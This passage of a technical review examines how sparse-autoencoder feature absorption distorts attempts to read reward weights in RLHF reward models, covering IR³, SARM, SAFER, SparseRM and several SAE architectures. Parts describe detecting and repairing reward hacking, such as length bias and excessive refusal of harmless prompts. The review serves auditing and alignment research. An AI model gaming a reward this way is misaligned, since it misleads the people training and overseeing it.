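IR³, the pipeline by Beigi and colleagues, comes closest to IRL over latents. Joselowitz and colleagues had earlier fitted a reward to a language model's hidden representations without an SAE, and Beigi and colleagues note that other recent work has mainly used IRL to guide training. In the IR³ setting, an investigator can sample from a language model as it was before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the responses. The investigator can't see the reward model or the training records.

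For each prompt, the researchers draw one response from the trained model and four from the original. They then train a separate network to give the trained model's response the highest score of the five. The probability that candidate $\tau_i$ came from the trained model is proportional to how much likelier that response is under the trained model than under the original. If the two models obey the exponential formula for reward training, this ratio is

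$$\frac{\pi_E(\tau_i\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau_i\mid x)}=\frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{Z(x)},$$

with the reward $R$ measured in units of $\beta$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and therefore impractical to compute, but it is the same for all five candidates and cancels:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,\tau_j)}} .$$

Recovering the reward is now an ordinary classification problem. Beigi and colleagues prove that the solution is unique except for an amount that depends only on the prompt.

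That leftover freedom matters when someone interprets individual weights. A latent that fires on every medical prompt, whatever the response, adds the same amount to all five candidates, so the data do not constrain its weight. Without absorption, this leaves the other weights unaffected. But suppose that "the response states a dose" only occurs when "the prompt is medical" does, and that its latent has absorbed the prompt feature's direction. Its weight is then $b_C+\delta b_P$, and the models' behaviour does not determine $b_P$. Absorption would therefore add an arbitrary term to a weight that the data could otherwise have determined.

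To test the recovered reward, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against five known reward models and compared each with its reconstruction. Spearman rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for every configuration, which is inconsistent with its table. The original and recovered rewards agreed on 83.8 to 87.8 percent of pairwise preferences, and their top tenths overlapped by 88.9 to 93.2 percent. The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of the models trained on the original rewards in 45.8 to 49.2 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference.

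These are good results for a reward inferred from samples alone. But they concern the reward network before any SAE is involved, so they provide no evidence about how well the later decomposition divides the reward among concepts.

### A dictionary of the auditor's network

Beigi and colleagues train a TopK SAE on the last activation before the reward network's linear head, where decoder-derived weights are exact. They hold the decoder columns at length 1, so an absorbing latent's weight would follow the rescaled version of the formula. They do not discuss absorption in the main text or the appendices. They also do not report the SAE's width or the number of latents it keeps per input, the two settings that changed the absorption rate most in the spelling tests.

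The extra term for reward errors in the SAE's loss cannot discourage absorption under strict nesting, since the reconstruction is perfect either way. When latents are scarce, it can strengthen the case for absorption. If the reconstruction misses the activation by a vector $e$, the loss is

$$\lVert e\rVert^2+\lambda\,(w_{\text{head}}\cdot e)^2 .$$

Suppose the SAE has only one latent available for "short". A clean dictionary must then leave out either the parent, which adds $1+\lambda b_P^2$ to the loss, or the child, which adds $1+\lambda b_C^2$. The absorbed dictionary leaves out neither and adds nothing to the loss. Raising $\lambda$ therefore never narrows the gap in loss between the two dictionaries, and widens it if the head rewards or penalises both concepts.

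In looser hierarchies, the child often appears with its parent but can appear alone. When it appears alone, the absorbing latent wrongly adds $\delta f_P$, and the loss is $\delta^2(1+\lambda b_P^2)$ instead of $\delta^2$. The extra term discourages absorption, most strongly for parents with a large reward. The pipeline may therefore be safer for a pair such as "refuses the request" and "apologises" than for pairs where one concept logically implies the other.

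The SAE also takes its activations from a reward network that the investigator built, not from the language model under audit. The audited model has 7 billion parameters, whereas the reward network has about 98 million and learns only to tell the two models' responses apart. The SAE's latents describe the distinctions that help the smaller network do this. A latent labelled "hedging" doesn't show that the audited model represents hedging, let alone as a single concept. The smaller network also affects whether a parent is active whenever its child is, so absorption rates measured in the audited model would not carry over.

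Training may not require the reward network to represent two concepts separately. If "agrees with the user" and "agrees with the user's false claim" earn the same reward, the last layer can represent both with one direction without losing accuracy. An SAE would then have no separate child feature to find. This would prevent this instance of absorption, but the investigator could no longer use the SAE to test whether the system treats false claims differently.

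### Flagging latents from a few hundred examples

To find the latents behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues collect responses that earn a high reward through a known flaw. They estimate that 100 to 500 such examples are enough. For each latent they compute the average contribution $\bar H_i$ on these examples, where the contribution is the weight times the activation, and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the contribution on ordinary data:

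$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They flag a latent if its average contribution is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2. Using contributions avoids the problem that an absorbing latent's weight understates its effect. But the index divides by the spread of single examples, which puts rare latents at a disadvantage.

Suppose a hacking concept occurs in 10 percent of ordinary responses and 90 percent of hacked ones, and that a latent covers some fraction of its cases and fires at a constant strength. The index is then easy to calculate:

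| Share of the concept's cases the latent covers | Fires on ordinary responses | Fires on hacked responses | $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 2.67 |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 1.84 |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.25 |

Every latent in the table is nine times as common in hacked responses, but the index flags only the one that covers the whole concept. This is because a latent must cover at least 59 percent of the cases to be flagged. If the main latent covers half of the cases and dozens of narrow latents absorb the rest, the index flags none of them. If the main latent covers 80 percent, the index flags it but misses every absorbing latent, and the reward on the other 20 percent stays in what the researchers call the clean reward.

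An appendix describes a permutation test that compares each latent's score with its score on random samples of the same size. This is fairer to rare latents, but a few hundred examples still contain little information about them. The latent in the last row would fire about twice in 200 hacked examples. Random samples would match that about 2 percent of the time, so the result probably wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing thousands of latents. There is also a 16 percent chance that the latent wouldn't fire at all.

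The method flagged 22 latents for a bias towards long answers and 19 for excessive refusal. GPT-4o labelled each latent from the passages that activated it most, and the researchers grouped similar labels into families. Of the 22 length latents, eight were for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. Grouping would help with ordinary feature splitting, because split latents have related labels. An absorbing latent with a label such as "short" would not join the right family even if the index flagged it. The passages came only from hacked responses, so a label could not show whether a latent covers a broader concept that also appears in ordinary responses.

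The summed contribution of the flagged latents separated hacked from ordinary responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking. The AUROC is the probability that a random hacked response scores higher than a random ordinary one. The reward model's own score reached 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules such as response length reached 0.58 to 0.79. The abstract's claim of more than 90 percent precision is harder to verify, because the detection table gives no precision at a fixed threshold and the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.78 to 0.84. Absorption would lower the method's figures by giving some hacked responses a low score, but missing relevant latents for any other reason would have the same effect.

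### Four repairs

The researchers then train the language model again, using the flagged latents in one of four ways. They drop those latents from the reward, subtract their contribution as a penalty, or cap their average contribution with a multiplier that rises whenever the model exceeds the cap. The fourth method, which avoids reinforcement learning, samples 16 responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest penalised reward if the flagged latents' contribution is low enough, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses.

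| Repair | Gap between proxy and true reward | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Drop the flagged latents | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalise them | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap their contribution | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tune on filtered samples | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The best method from earlier work reduced the gap to 1.08 and the refusals to 14.5 percent. The flagged latents must therefore have carried much of the reward for hacking, which counts against the most severe absorption scenarios for these concepts. The remaining gap and refusals could come from absorbing latents, other latents below the threshold, or errors in the recovered reward, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

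All four repairs act only through the flagged latents, so they can miss hacking that activates an absorbing latent instead. This is clearest in the filter for fine-tuning. If an absorbing latent fires on a hacked response in place of a flagged latent, the response's flagged contribution is near zero and it passes the filter. It also keeps the reward that similar responses have lost, so it is likely to score highest of the 16 and enter the training data. One could check for this directly by reading the highest-scoring responses after a repair and looking for hacking that involves particular topics or phrases.

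### Weights fitted on a frozen encoder

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds the dictionary into the reward model itself. Its system, called SARM, cuts a Llama-3 model off at its middle layer and passes the activation of the final token through an SAE encoder. The reward is then a weighted sum of the latents,

$$R=\sum_i w_i f_i ,$$

with no later layers to complicate the reading. The researchers first train the SAE on the last token of each sentence in a general corpus, because they want latents for the meaning of a whole passage instead of single words. They then freeze the encoder and fit the weights $w_i$ to about 80,000 preference pairs.

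These weights are fitted, so an absorbing latent should receive $b_P+b_C$ if the fit runs to completion. The fit probably stops before then, because three passes over the data in batches of 512 give only about 470 updates, at a low learning rate. Stopping a fit early has much the same effect as penalizing the weights. Latents that rarely fire also receive few informative updates, so their weights may reflect their starting values more than the preferences in the data.

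SARM freezes the encoder but continues to train the language-model layers below it, so the activations that reach the encoder change, and what the latents detect can change too. Those layers could learn to activate the parent's latent on the child's cases, or they could leave it inactive there and rely on the child's latent. Both options can produce the same total reward, and the training objective does not favor the more readable one. SARM also discards the decoder, where an auditor would look for a parent's direction inside a child's latent. The auditor could retrieve the decoder from the earlier training stage, but it describes activations from before the lower layers changed.

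The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, against 72.5 for the best other reward model in the comparison. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the SAE's latents help with prediction.

The most informative result for absorption is one that the researchers treat as a routine check. Using a smaller Llama model, they varied the dictionary from 8 to 32 times the size of the activation, and the benchmark score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. When they varied the number of active latents from 48 to 240, the score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9. Similar changes in width and sparsity altered the absorption rate considerably in the spelling tests. If they also did so here, the change in absorption barely affected the benchmark score, as one would expect of a measure that depends only on the total reward.

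SARM's published latents show how hard the weights are to interpret. Five of them respond to harmful content and have similar negative weights:

| Label | Weight ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| Instruction for committing illegal action | −5.46 |

Instructions for an illegal act are a kind of harmful advice, so these latents could include a parent and its children. The reward model may penalise each concept separately, or it may apply a single penalty for harm that appears on whichever latent fires. Both would produce the same weights, and the researchers cannot distinguish them using labels based on activating passages.

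A more basic problem is that some labels poorly describe the text their latents fire on. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both the "calculations and programming" latent and the "general advice" latent. The "ethical considerations" latent fires on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The researchers acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee latents that match the concepts people want.

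### Strengthening one latent's weight

In SARM's case study on editing, the researchers search for latents related to safety and choose the one that best separates safe from unsafe responses in one dataset. They then multiply its weight by a constant and measure rewards on RewardBench 2. Rewards rise for the target set, which contains the preferred responses to safety questions, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses hardly changes.

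SARM correctly claims that an edit doesn't affect inputs on which the latent is inactive. The stable distribution outside the target set is evidence that the latent seldom fires strongly on unrelated responses. It doesn't show that the latent fires on every safe response, and absorption stops it from firing on some of them.

An upward shift in the reward distribution doesn't rule out absorption. Suppose the main latent for refusals of dangerous requests fires on 80 percent of them and gives each a reward of 1. Narrower latents that have absorbed the refusal direction give the other 20 percent the same reward. Doubling the main latent's weight raises the average reward from 1 to 1.8, and a plot of the distribution shows a clear move to the right. But the reward for the other 20 percent is still 1, so two groups that were rewarded equally before the edit now differ by a factor of two.

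The case study is also a favourable test, since a latent chosen for separating safe and unsafe responses is likely to have fewer gaps than most. A stricter version would report what share of the target responses had rewards that the edit left exactly unchanged, and what those responses had in common. The latent should be inactive on unsafe or irrelevant responses, but if the unchanged ones were safe responses on a few recurring topics, absorption would be a likely explanation. SARM's researchers could make this count from activations they already have.

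### When linear attribution fails

A reward weight can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. Nadaf tested whether linear attribution predicts the causal effects of model components, rather than SAE latents, in two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each of the 32 layers has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these 64 components adds a vector to the head's input activation. A component's attributed contribution is the inner product of its vector with $w_{\text{head}}$. To measure the causal effect, Nadaf replaced the component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and recorded the change in reward.

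| Category of preference pair | Skywork, rank correlation | ArmoRM, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution predicted causal effects, these correlations would be close to 1. On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last MLP had the largest attributed contribution, at 5.60 units of reward, but the late MLPs had almost no causal effect. The first MLP had the largest causal effect, at 30.31. Nadaf explains this by redundancy in the model, where parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late component but nothing downstream can replace an early one.

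Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so the result is weaker than it appears from the averages. The two measures also differ by design. Attribution counts only what a component writes directly into the final activation, but the first MLP also influences every later layer. Swapping its output between two responses inserts information about different words at each position. An effect of 30 is several times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in that category, so the swap may have pushed the model far outside its normal range. The experiment does show that measuring a component's attributed contribution cannot replace intervening on it.

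For SAE latents, attribution and causal effect can differ only at layers before the one that feeds the linear head. Nadaf also projected each layer's activation onto $w_{\text{head}}$ and found that Skywork's preference between two responses reached half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the network. Weights derived from the decoder at a middle layer would therefore leave out most of what the later layers do with a latent. Nadaf proposes decomposing reward by SAE latents as a next experiment but has not run it.

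Either this failure or absorption could explain any surprising weight, but an intervention can help distinguish them. If an SAE reads an early layer and changing a latent has a different effect from the one its weight predicts, linear attribution has failed. If the effect matches the weight but the latent's label doesn't explain it, the latent may have absorbed another concept. The effect matches the weight under absorption because the parent's direction is part of the latent. Both problems can occur together, so a mismatch does not rule out absorption.

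Nadaf's other measurements may include a real case of parent and child features with opposite rewards. He extracted a direction for agreement from contrasting examples and added it to Skywork's activations, which raised the reward by about 1 unit per unit added. In a separate test, Skywork gave a much higher reward to an honest correction than to flattering agreement with a false claim. If agreement raises the reward and agreeing with a false claim carries a larger penalty, a latent for false agreement that absorbs the agreement feature would have a negative weight that understates the penalty specific to falsehood.

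The evidence for this case is thin. The test of false agreement used two pairs of responses. All six concept directions that Nadaf extracted also point towards higher reward in Skywork, including those for confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. The six directions probably share something general, such as response quality, so the effect of the "agreement" direction may have little to do with agreement.

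### How other studies select latents

Investigators rarely examine every latent, and the rule they use to choose a few determines whether absorbing latents are among them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, train an SAE with 16,384 latents on a reward model and add up each latent's activation over all preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and all rejected ones, $h_i^-$. They rank latents by the size of

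$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all latents. GPT-4o then rates the top latents for relevance to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 with the highest rating.

An absorbing latent could fail at either step. The constant $C$ pulls the scores of rare latents towards zero. A latent with a tenth of the average total activation scores at most 0.09, even if it fires only on preferred responses, while the top latent scored 0.59. A latent that passes the ranking may still have a label about a particular topic, and GPT-4o would then give it a low safety rating.

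The omission matters less for SAFER than it would for an audit, because Li and colleagues use the latents to find influential training data, not to infer reward weights. When they reversed the labels on the 5 percent of preference pairs that the latents ranked highest, the smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its general chat score did not fall. Missing some pairs because of absorption does little harm as long as the latents still identify enough of the relevant ones.

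Investigators can also rank latents by causal effect, setting each one to zero on real responses and measuring the change in reward. This method finds absorbing latents if their concept occurs in the sample, because they affect the reward. But it doesn't correct their labels, so an investigator would still credit the parent's share of the effect to the child.

*SparseRM* selects the 128 latents that fire more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones by the widest margin, and the 128 with the widest margin in the other direction. Because there are equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, a latent that fires on 1 percent of all responses can have firing rates that differ by at most two percentage points between the groups. Narrow absorbing latents are therefore unlikely to be selected.

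SparseRM's next step reduces the damage. It takes the inner product of the model's activation with each selected decoder direction, rather than using the latents' activations. On "short", the model's activation still contains the "starts with S" direction, so the inner product with the parent's decoder is 1 even though the parent latent is inactive. A selection that includes the parent but omits the child therefore no longer misses the child's cases.

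Absorption still affects the weights when both directions are present, but it now distorts the parent's weight and leaves the child's correct. For orthogonal features of length 1, and before any rescaling of the decoder, the two inner products are

$$q_P=P,\qquad q_C=C+\delta P .$$

The child's inner product now responds to every word that starts with S, because its decoder contains the parent's direction. Writing the true reward in these terms gives

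$$b_P P+b_C C=(b_P-\delta b_C)\,q_P+b_C\,q_C .$$

The child's weight equals its true reward, but the parent's weight is off by $\delta b_C$. If "short" has no reward of its own, both weights are correct. If "short" is a real exception with $b_C=-b_P$ and absorption is complete, the parent's weight is twice its true value.

SparseRM's reward head is a small nonlinear network, so these weights can't be read from it, and the calculation describes a linear version of the method. Accuracy on three datasets was 90.2 to 94.4 percent with the inner products, compared with 88.4 to 92.4 percent with the latents' own activations. But random directions reached 88.0 to 93.0 percent, about the same as the activations. Most of the information about these preferences is evidently easy to recover from almost any set of 256 directions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen latents are the concepts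 behind the reward.

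## Tests of dictionaries designed to absorb less

All of these pipelines might assign reward more accurately if they used a dictionary with less absorption. The simplest approach would be to change the settings of an ordinary SAE, since absorption falls in narrower SAEs and in those with a higher L0. But a higher L0 makes latents fire on unrelated inputs, and a narrower SAE has more hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features because the dictionary lacks room for both. *Feature Hedging* measures hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing its training. If an old latent contained part of another feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent, so the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and was still above zero at 65,536.

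No width in that range removes both faults, so researchers have changed the loss or the architecture instead. They scored the resulting dictionaries on absorption, reconstruction and other general measures, but not on reward attribution.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE numbers its latents and must reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first $m_1$ latents, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving out a term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, the loss is

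$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(\lVert a-\hat a_m\rVert_2^2+\lambda S_m\Big),$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is the sparsity cost of those latents.

The two-feature model from the absorption proof shows why this helps. Suppose the first level contains the parent's latent and only the second level adds the child's. On an input with both features, the parent's latent supplies $(1-\delta)f_P$. The first-level reconstruction misses all of $f_C$ and a share $\delta$ of $f_P$, so its squared error is $1+\delta^2$. In an ordinary SAE, the child's latent would supply what is missing without adding to the loss. Here the first level doesn't include that latent, so full absorption ($\delta=1$) doubles the level's error on "short" from 1 to 2.

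With an L1 penalty, some absorption still lowers the loss. It reduces the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$ at each of the two levels, so the net change in loss is $\delta^2-2\lambda\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta=\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best SAE in this family has 10 percent absorption instead of 100 percent. The Matryoshka SAEs that researchers usually test use BatchTopK and have no L1 penalty. In these SAEs, absorption leaves one fewer latent active only when it is complete, which is also when the first-level error is largest.

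The nested loss protects a parent from absorption only if the parent's latent is in an earlier level than the child's. When both latents are in the same level, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the loss favours absorption as much as in an ordinary SAE. Early levels favour common concepts, such as the very common "starts with S". A concept such as "agrees with the user's false claim" may be so rare in ordinary text that it and its parent both end up in the last level. First-letter tests may therefore overstate how much Matryoshka training would help with the concepts an auditor cares about.

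Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka type had the best absorption scores, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. They reported a 30 to 40 percent advantage for hierarchical SAEs on absorption and one other measure. The Matryoshka type's reconstructions were slightly worse, and at an L0 below 100 they ranked fifth of the seven at preserving the model's predictions.

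The advantage is less consistent on GPT-2 Small. Cao and colleagues trained SAEs on its fifth layer at an L0 of 32 to 80 and found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK ones. Dalili and Mahdavi compared three standard types on the seventh layer at an L0 of 120. BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full first-letter absorption, while Matryoshka had the lowest average absorption across their ten concept families. TopK's average was about six points higher than Matryoshka's, but its standard deviation across three training runs was 18 points, so the difference may be chance.

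The other measure on which Karvonen and colleagues found a large advantage resembles editing a reward. They train a linear classifier on biased data, so that it learns, for example, both a person's profession and their gender. They then set a small number of latents for the unwanted concept to zero and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on the wanted one improves. A linear reward head has the same mathematical form as this classifier, and deleting an unwanted reward is the same operation. If absorbing latents carried the unwanted concept but were not among those set to zero, some of the bias would remain.

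Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test with 20 latents removed. They generally improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while most other types got worse. These results are the closest evidence so far that a dictionary with less absorption would make reward edits more complete, and they involve concepts other than letters. But the advantage did not appear on the small model Pythia-160M. The test also measures the joint effect of a set of latents chosen with labelled data, so it does not check whether each latent's weight matches its label.

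Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a Matryoshka loss, so an investigator who downloads an SAE may already have this kind of dictionary.

### Feature hedging and the weights it produces

The main objection to Matryoshka SAEs is that their inner levels are narrow SAEs, which hedge the most. The innermost level of Cao and colleagues' four-level Matryoshka SAE, for instance, has 1,536 latents. *Feature Hedging* concludes that the nested loss reduces absorption but increases hedging.

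The effect on a reward weight can be worked out from the smallest case, an inner level with a single latent for a parent and its child. Let the latent's direction be $\cos\theta\,f_P+\sin\theta\,f_C$, where $\theta=0$ would represent the parent alone. The squared error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the rate at which both features occur and $p_{10}$ the rate at which the parent occurs alone. With the toy model's rates of 0.05 and 0.20, $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the latent contains 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent. The single-latent SAE that *Feature Hedging* trained at these rates learned a ratio of about a quarter.

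Now add a second level with a latent for the child. It has to correct what the first latent got wrong on inputs with both features. That error is orthogonal to the first latent, so the second latent's direction is $\cos\theta\,f_C-\sin\theta\,f_P$. The decoder-derived weights are then

$$\omega_P=0.97\,b_P+0.23\,b_C,\qquad \omega_C=0.97\,b_C-0.23\,b_P .$$

Under hedging, some of the child's reward moves to the parent, whereas absorption moves the parent's reward to the child. The child's weight also changes by a share of the parent's reward, but with the opposite sign from absorption:

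| True rewards $(b_P, b_C)$ | Weights under full absorption | Weights under hedging |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.97 and −0.23 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 0.74 and −1.20 |

When "short" has no separate reward, the inferred weights suggest a preference for the word under absorption and a mild dislike of it under hedging. When "short" is a real exception, absorption hides it, while hedging exaggerates it. Hedging at this strength seems less of a problem for an audit, because the signs in the second row are right and the exception stays visible. These figures assume that the inner level reaches its own best solution. The outer level probably pulls the directions back towards the true features, which would reduce the errors.

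An absorption score can't detect this problem. On an input with both features, the hedged parent latent supplies 1.17 units of the parent's direction, more than the 1 unit in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues' measure gives such a token a score of zero, meaning no absorption. The score is also zero on inputs with the parent alone, because no other latent fires. The dictionary therefore gets a perfect absorption score even though both of its reward weights are wrong.

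Hedging also occurs between features that are merely correlated. For a positive correlation, *Feature Hedging* found that raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the hedging, because a mixed latent would fire slightly more often than a clean one. BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, which may be why they hedged more than L1 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In a toy model, a feature that had no latent and was independent of the others still entered the decoder's constant term, at a strength of 0.2, equal to the feature's firing rate. Part of that feature's reward would then appear in the constant of the reward formula, where no label refers to it.

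*Feature Hedging* proposes balancing absorption and hedging by giving each level of a Matryoshka SAE its own loss coefficient. A larger coefficient on the inner levels reduces absorption but increases hedging. The paper reports that tuning the coefficients makes latents cleaner, though both faults remain. The formula for $\theta$ suggests why no setting eliminates them. If the child were present in half of the parent's cases instead of a fifth, the parent's latent would contain 0.62 units of the child for each unit of the parent, so coefficients that suit one pair would be wrong for another.

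### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE favours general latents early in the dictionary but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general ones. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each latent one parent from an earlier level, or a root that is always on. A latent can fire only if its parent does:

$$f_C^{*}=\begin{cases} f_C & \text{if } f_P^{*}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

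This rules out full absorption between a linked parent and child, because setting the parent's latent to zero would set the child's to zero too. Partial absorption is still possible, since the parent's latent only has to be above zero for the child's to be active. To address this, the Tree SAE uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka one, which trains the first level to reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two levels to reconstruct it together, and so on.

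The tree's links can't prevent every case of absorption. "Short" starts with S and is also an adjective, and neither concept contains the other, so a tree can place the word under only one of them. The gate would then not stop the "short" latent from absorbing the other concept. First-level latents, which have only the root above them, account for 26 of the active latents in the two-level Tree SAE with an L0 of 32.

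Cao and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents. Its first-letter absorption was about the same as that of Matryoshka SAEs and much lower than that of TopK SAEs. It absorbed less than Matryoshka SAEs with 6,000 latents and about as much with 49,000. It also reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. The main drawback is dead latents, which never fire. A child assigned to an inactive parent can't fire, so it receives no training. Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by periodically moving dead children to parents with a large accumulated loss, but they still report more dead latents than in other SAEs.

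For a reward analysis, the recorded links may be more useful than the absorption score. If the gate works as intended and the parent's latent fires at full strength on the child's cases, the child's weight measures how the reward for "short" differs from the reward for other words that start with S. An investigator who can see the link knows to interpret the weight this way and to add the parent's contribution when calculating the total reward for "short".

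It is therefore very important that the links are correct. To test them, Cao and colleagues trained a probe for each child's concept and checked whether the decoders of both parent and child were among the five that best matched the probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other types, though some linked pairs still failed. The test covered whatever concepts the dictionary had learned, not just first letters, but it measured whether the links make sense and did not measure absorption.

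The same paper reports that parents and children have nearly orthogonal decoders, with an average cosine of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. These low averages don't show that either SAE has little absorption, even though full absorption in the two-feature model gives a cosine of 0.71. The sample included only pairs in which the parent's latent fires every time the child's does, which excludes fully absorbed pairs by definition.

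### Giving a concept several directions

Dalili and Mahdavi designed the subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, for concepts such as months that occupy several dimensions. It replaces each latent with a group of directions that switch on and off together. For group $k$, the encoder computes a low-dimensional vector $p_k=E_k a$. The SAE keeps the $s$ groups whose vectors have the largest norms and adds $D_k p_k$ to the reconstruction for each. Sparsity is measured by the number of active groups, so silencing one direction within an active group does not increase it. A penalty on the size of the combined map $D_kE_k$ encourages each group to use only as many dimensions as its concept needs.

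On GPT-2 Small, the researchers trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. This matched the other SAEs' total of 24,576 directions and L0 of 120. The reconstruction score below is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| SAE on GPT-2 Small | Absorption on concept families | Reconstruction | Interpretability score |
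|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 23.9% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

SASA loses about three times as much predictive performance as the others, though the loss is small, and its groups are slightly harder to describe. In the first-letter test, its full-absorption rate was 8.7 percent, and the next lowest was BatchTopK's, at 21.4 percent. For Mistral-7B, the rate was 4.4 percent with SASA and 17.0 percent with the comparison SAE, but another team had trained that SAE.

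Group size matters much more for concept families than for first letters. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, average absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 percent on concept families, close to the Matryoshka figure, but only from 11.3 to 13.9 percent on first letters. Most of the gain on families therefore depends on wide groups. This fits the idea that concepts such as months scatter because they have several dimensions. It also fits the simpler explanation that counting six directions as one unit leaves less for other units to contribute.

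SASA makes a single reward weight harder to define. With a linear reward head, group $k$ contributes

$$w_{\text{head}}\cdot D_kp_k=(D_k^{\top}w_{\text{head}})\cdot p_k ,$$

so the group has six weights instead of one. Their individual values mean little, because rotating the six coordinates in the encoder and reversing the rotation in the decoder changes neither the output nor the loss. An investigator can interpret only the group's total contribution on a given input. For a group that represents weekdays, that total could be positive on "Friday" and negative on "Monday".

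This keeps a reward for weekdays in general from looking like seven separate preferences. But if one group contains both a parent and its child, the group's total mixes $b_P$ and $b_C$ just as an absorbing latent does. To separate them, the investigator would have to compare contributions on inputs with and without the child.

An intervention suggests that the groups are still incomplete. Dalili and Mahdavi took prompts that led Mistral-7B to name a month and removed the part of the activation that lay in the month group's directions. The probability of a month name fell from 86.1 to 40.9 percent, and the same test for weekdays gave a fall from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. Removing directions from unrelated groups had almost no effect. Since about half of the original probability remained, other parts of the activation, or information at other layers and positions, must also support these answers.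 Deleting the reward of one such group might similarly leave part of a preference in place.

### Freezing the encoders of useful latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start from an ordinary Matryoshka SAE and look for latents that remain useful when they retrain the rest. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in its smallest reconstruction by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient of the language model's prediction loss along its decoder direction.
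2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Copy the core's encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, and 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two. They used these latents' encoder directions to train new SAEs with 65,000 latents. The new SAEs had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs of the same width on the same layer, but their interpretability score dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. Finding the core took seven full training runs, after which each new SAE takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary one.

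The proof of absorption suggests why freezing could help. A parent's latent has a gap because its encoder contains the term $-\delta f_C$, and a frozen encoder direction can't acquire that term during later training. But freezing also preserves any existing gap, and the core encoders come from Matryoshka SAEs that may contain both absorption and hedging. In the main version of the method, core latents don't compete with other latents to be active, which removes the benefit of silencing them. This seems to matter less, since a version in which they do compete gave similar results.

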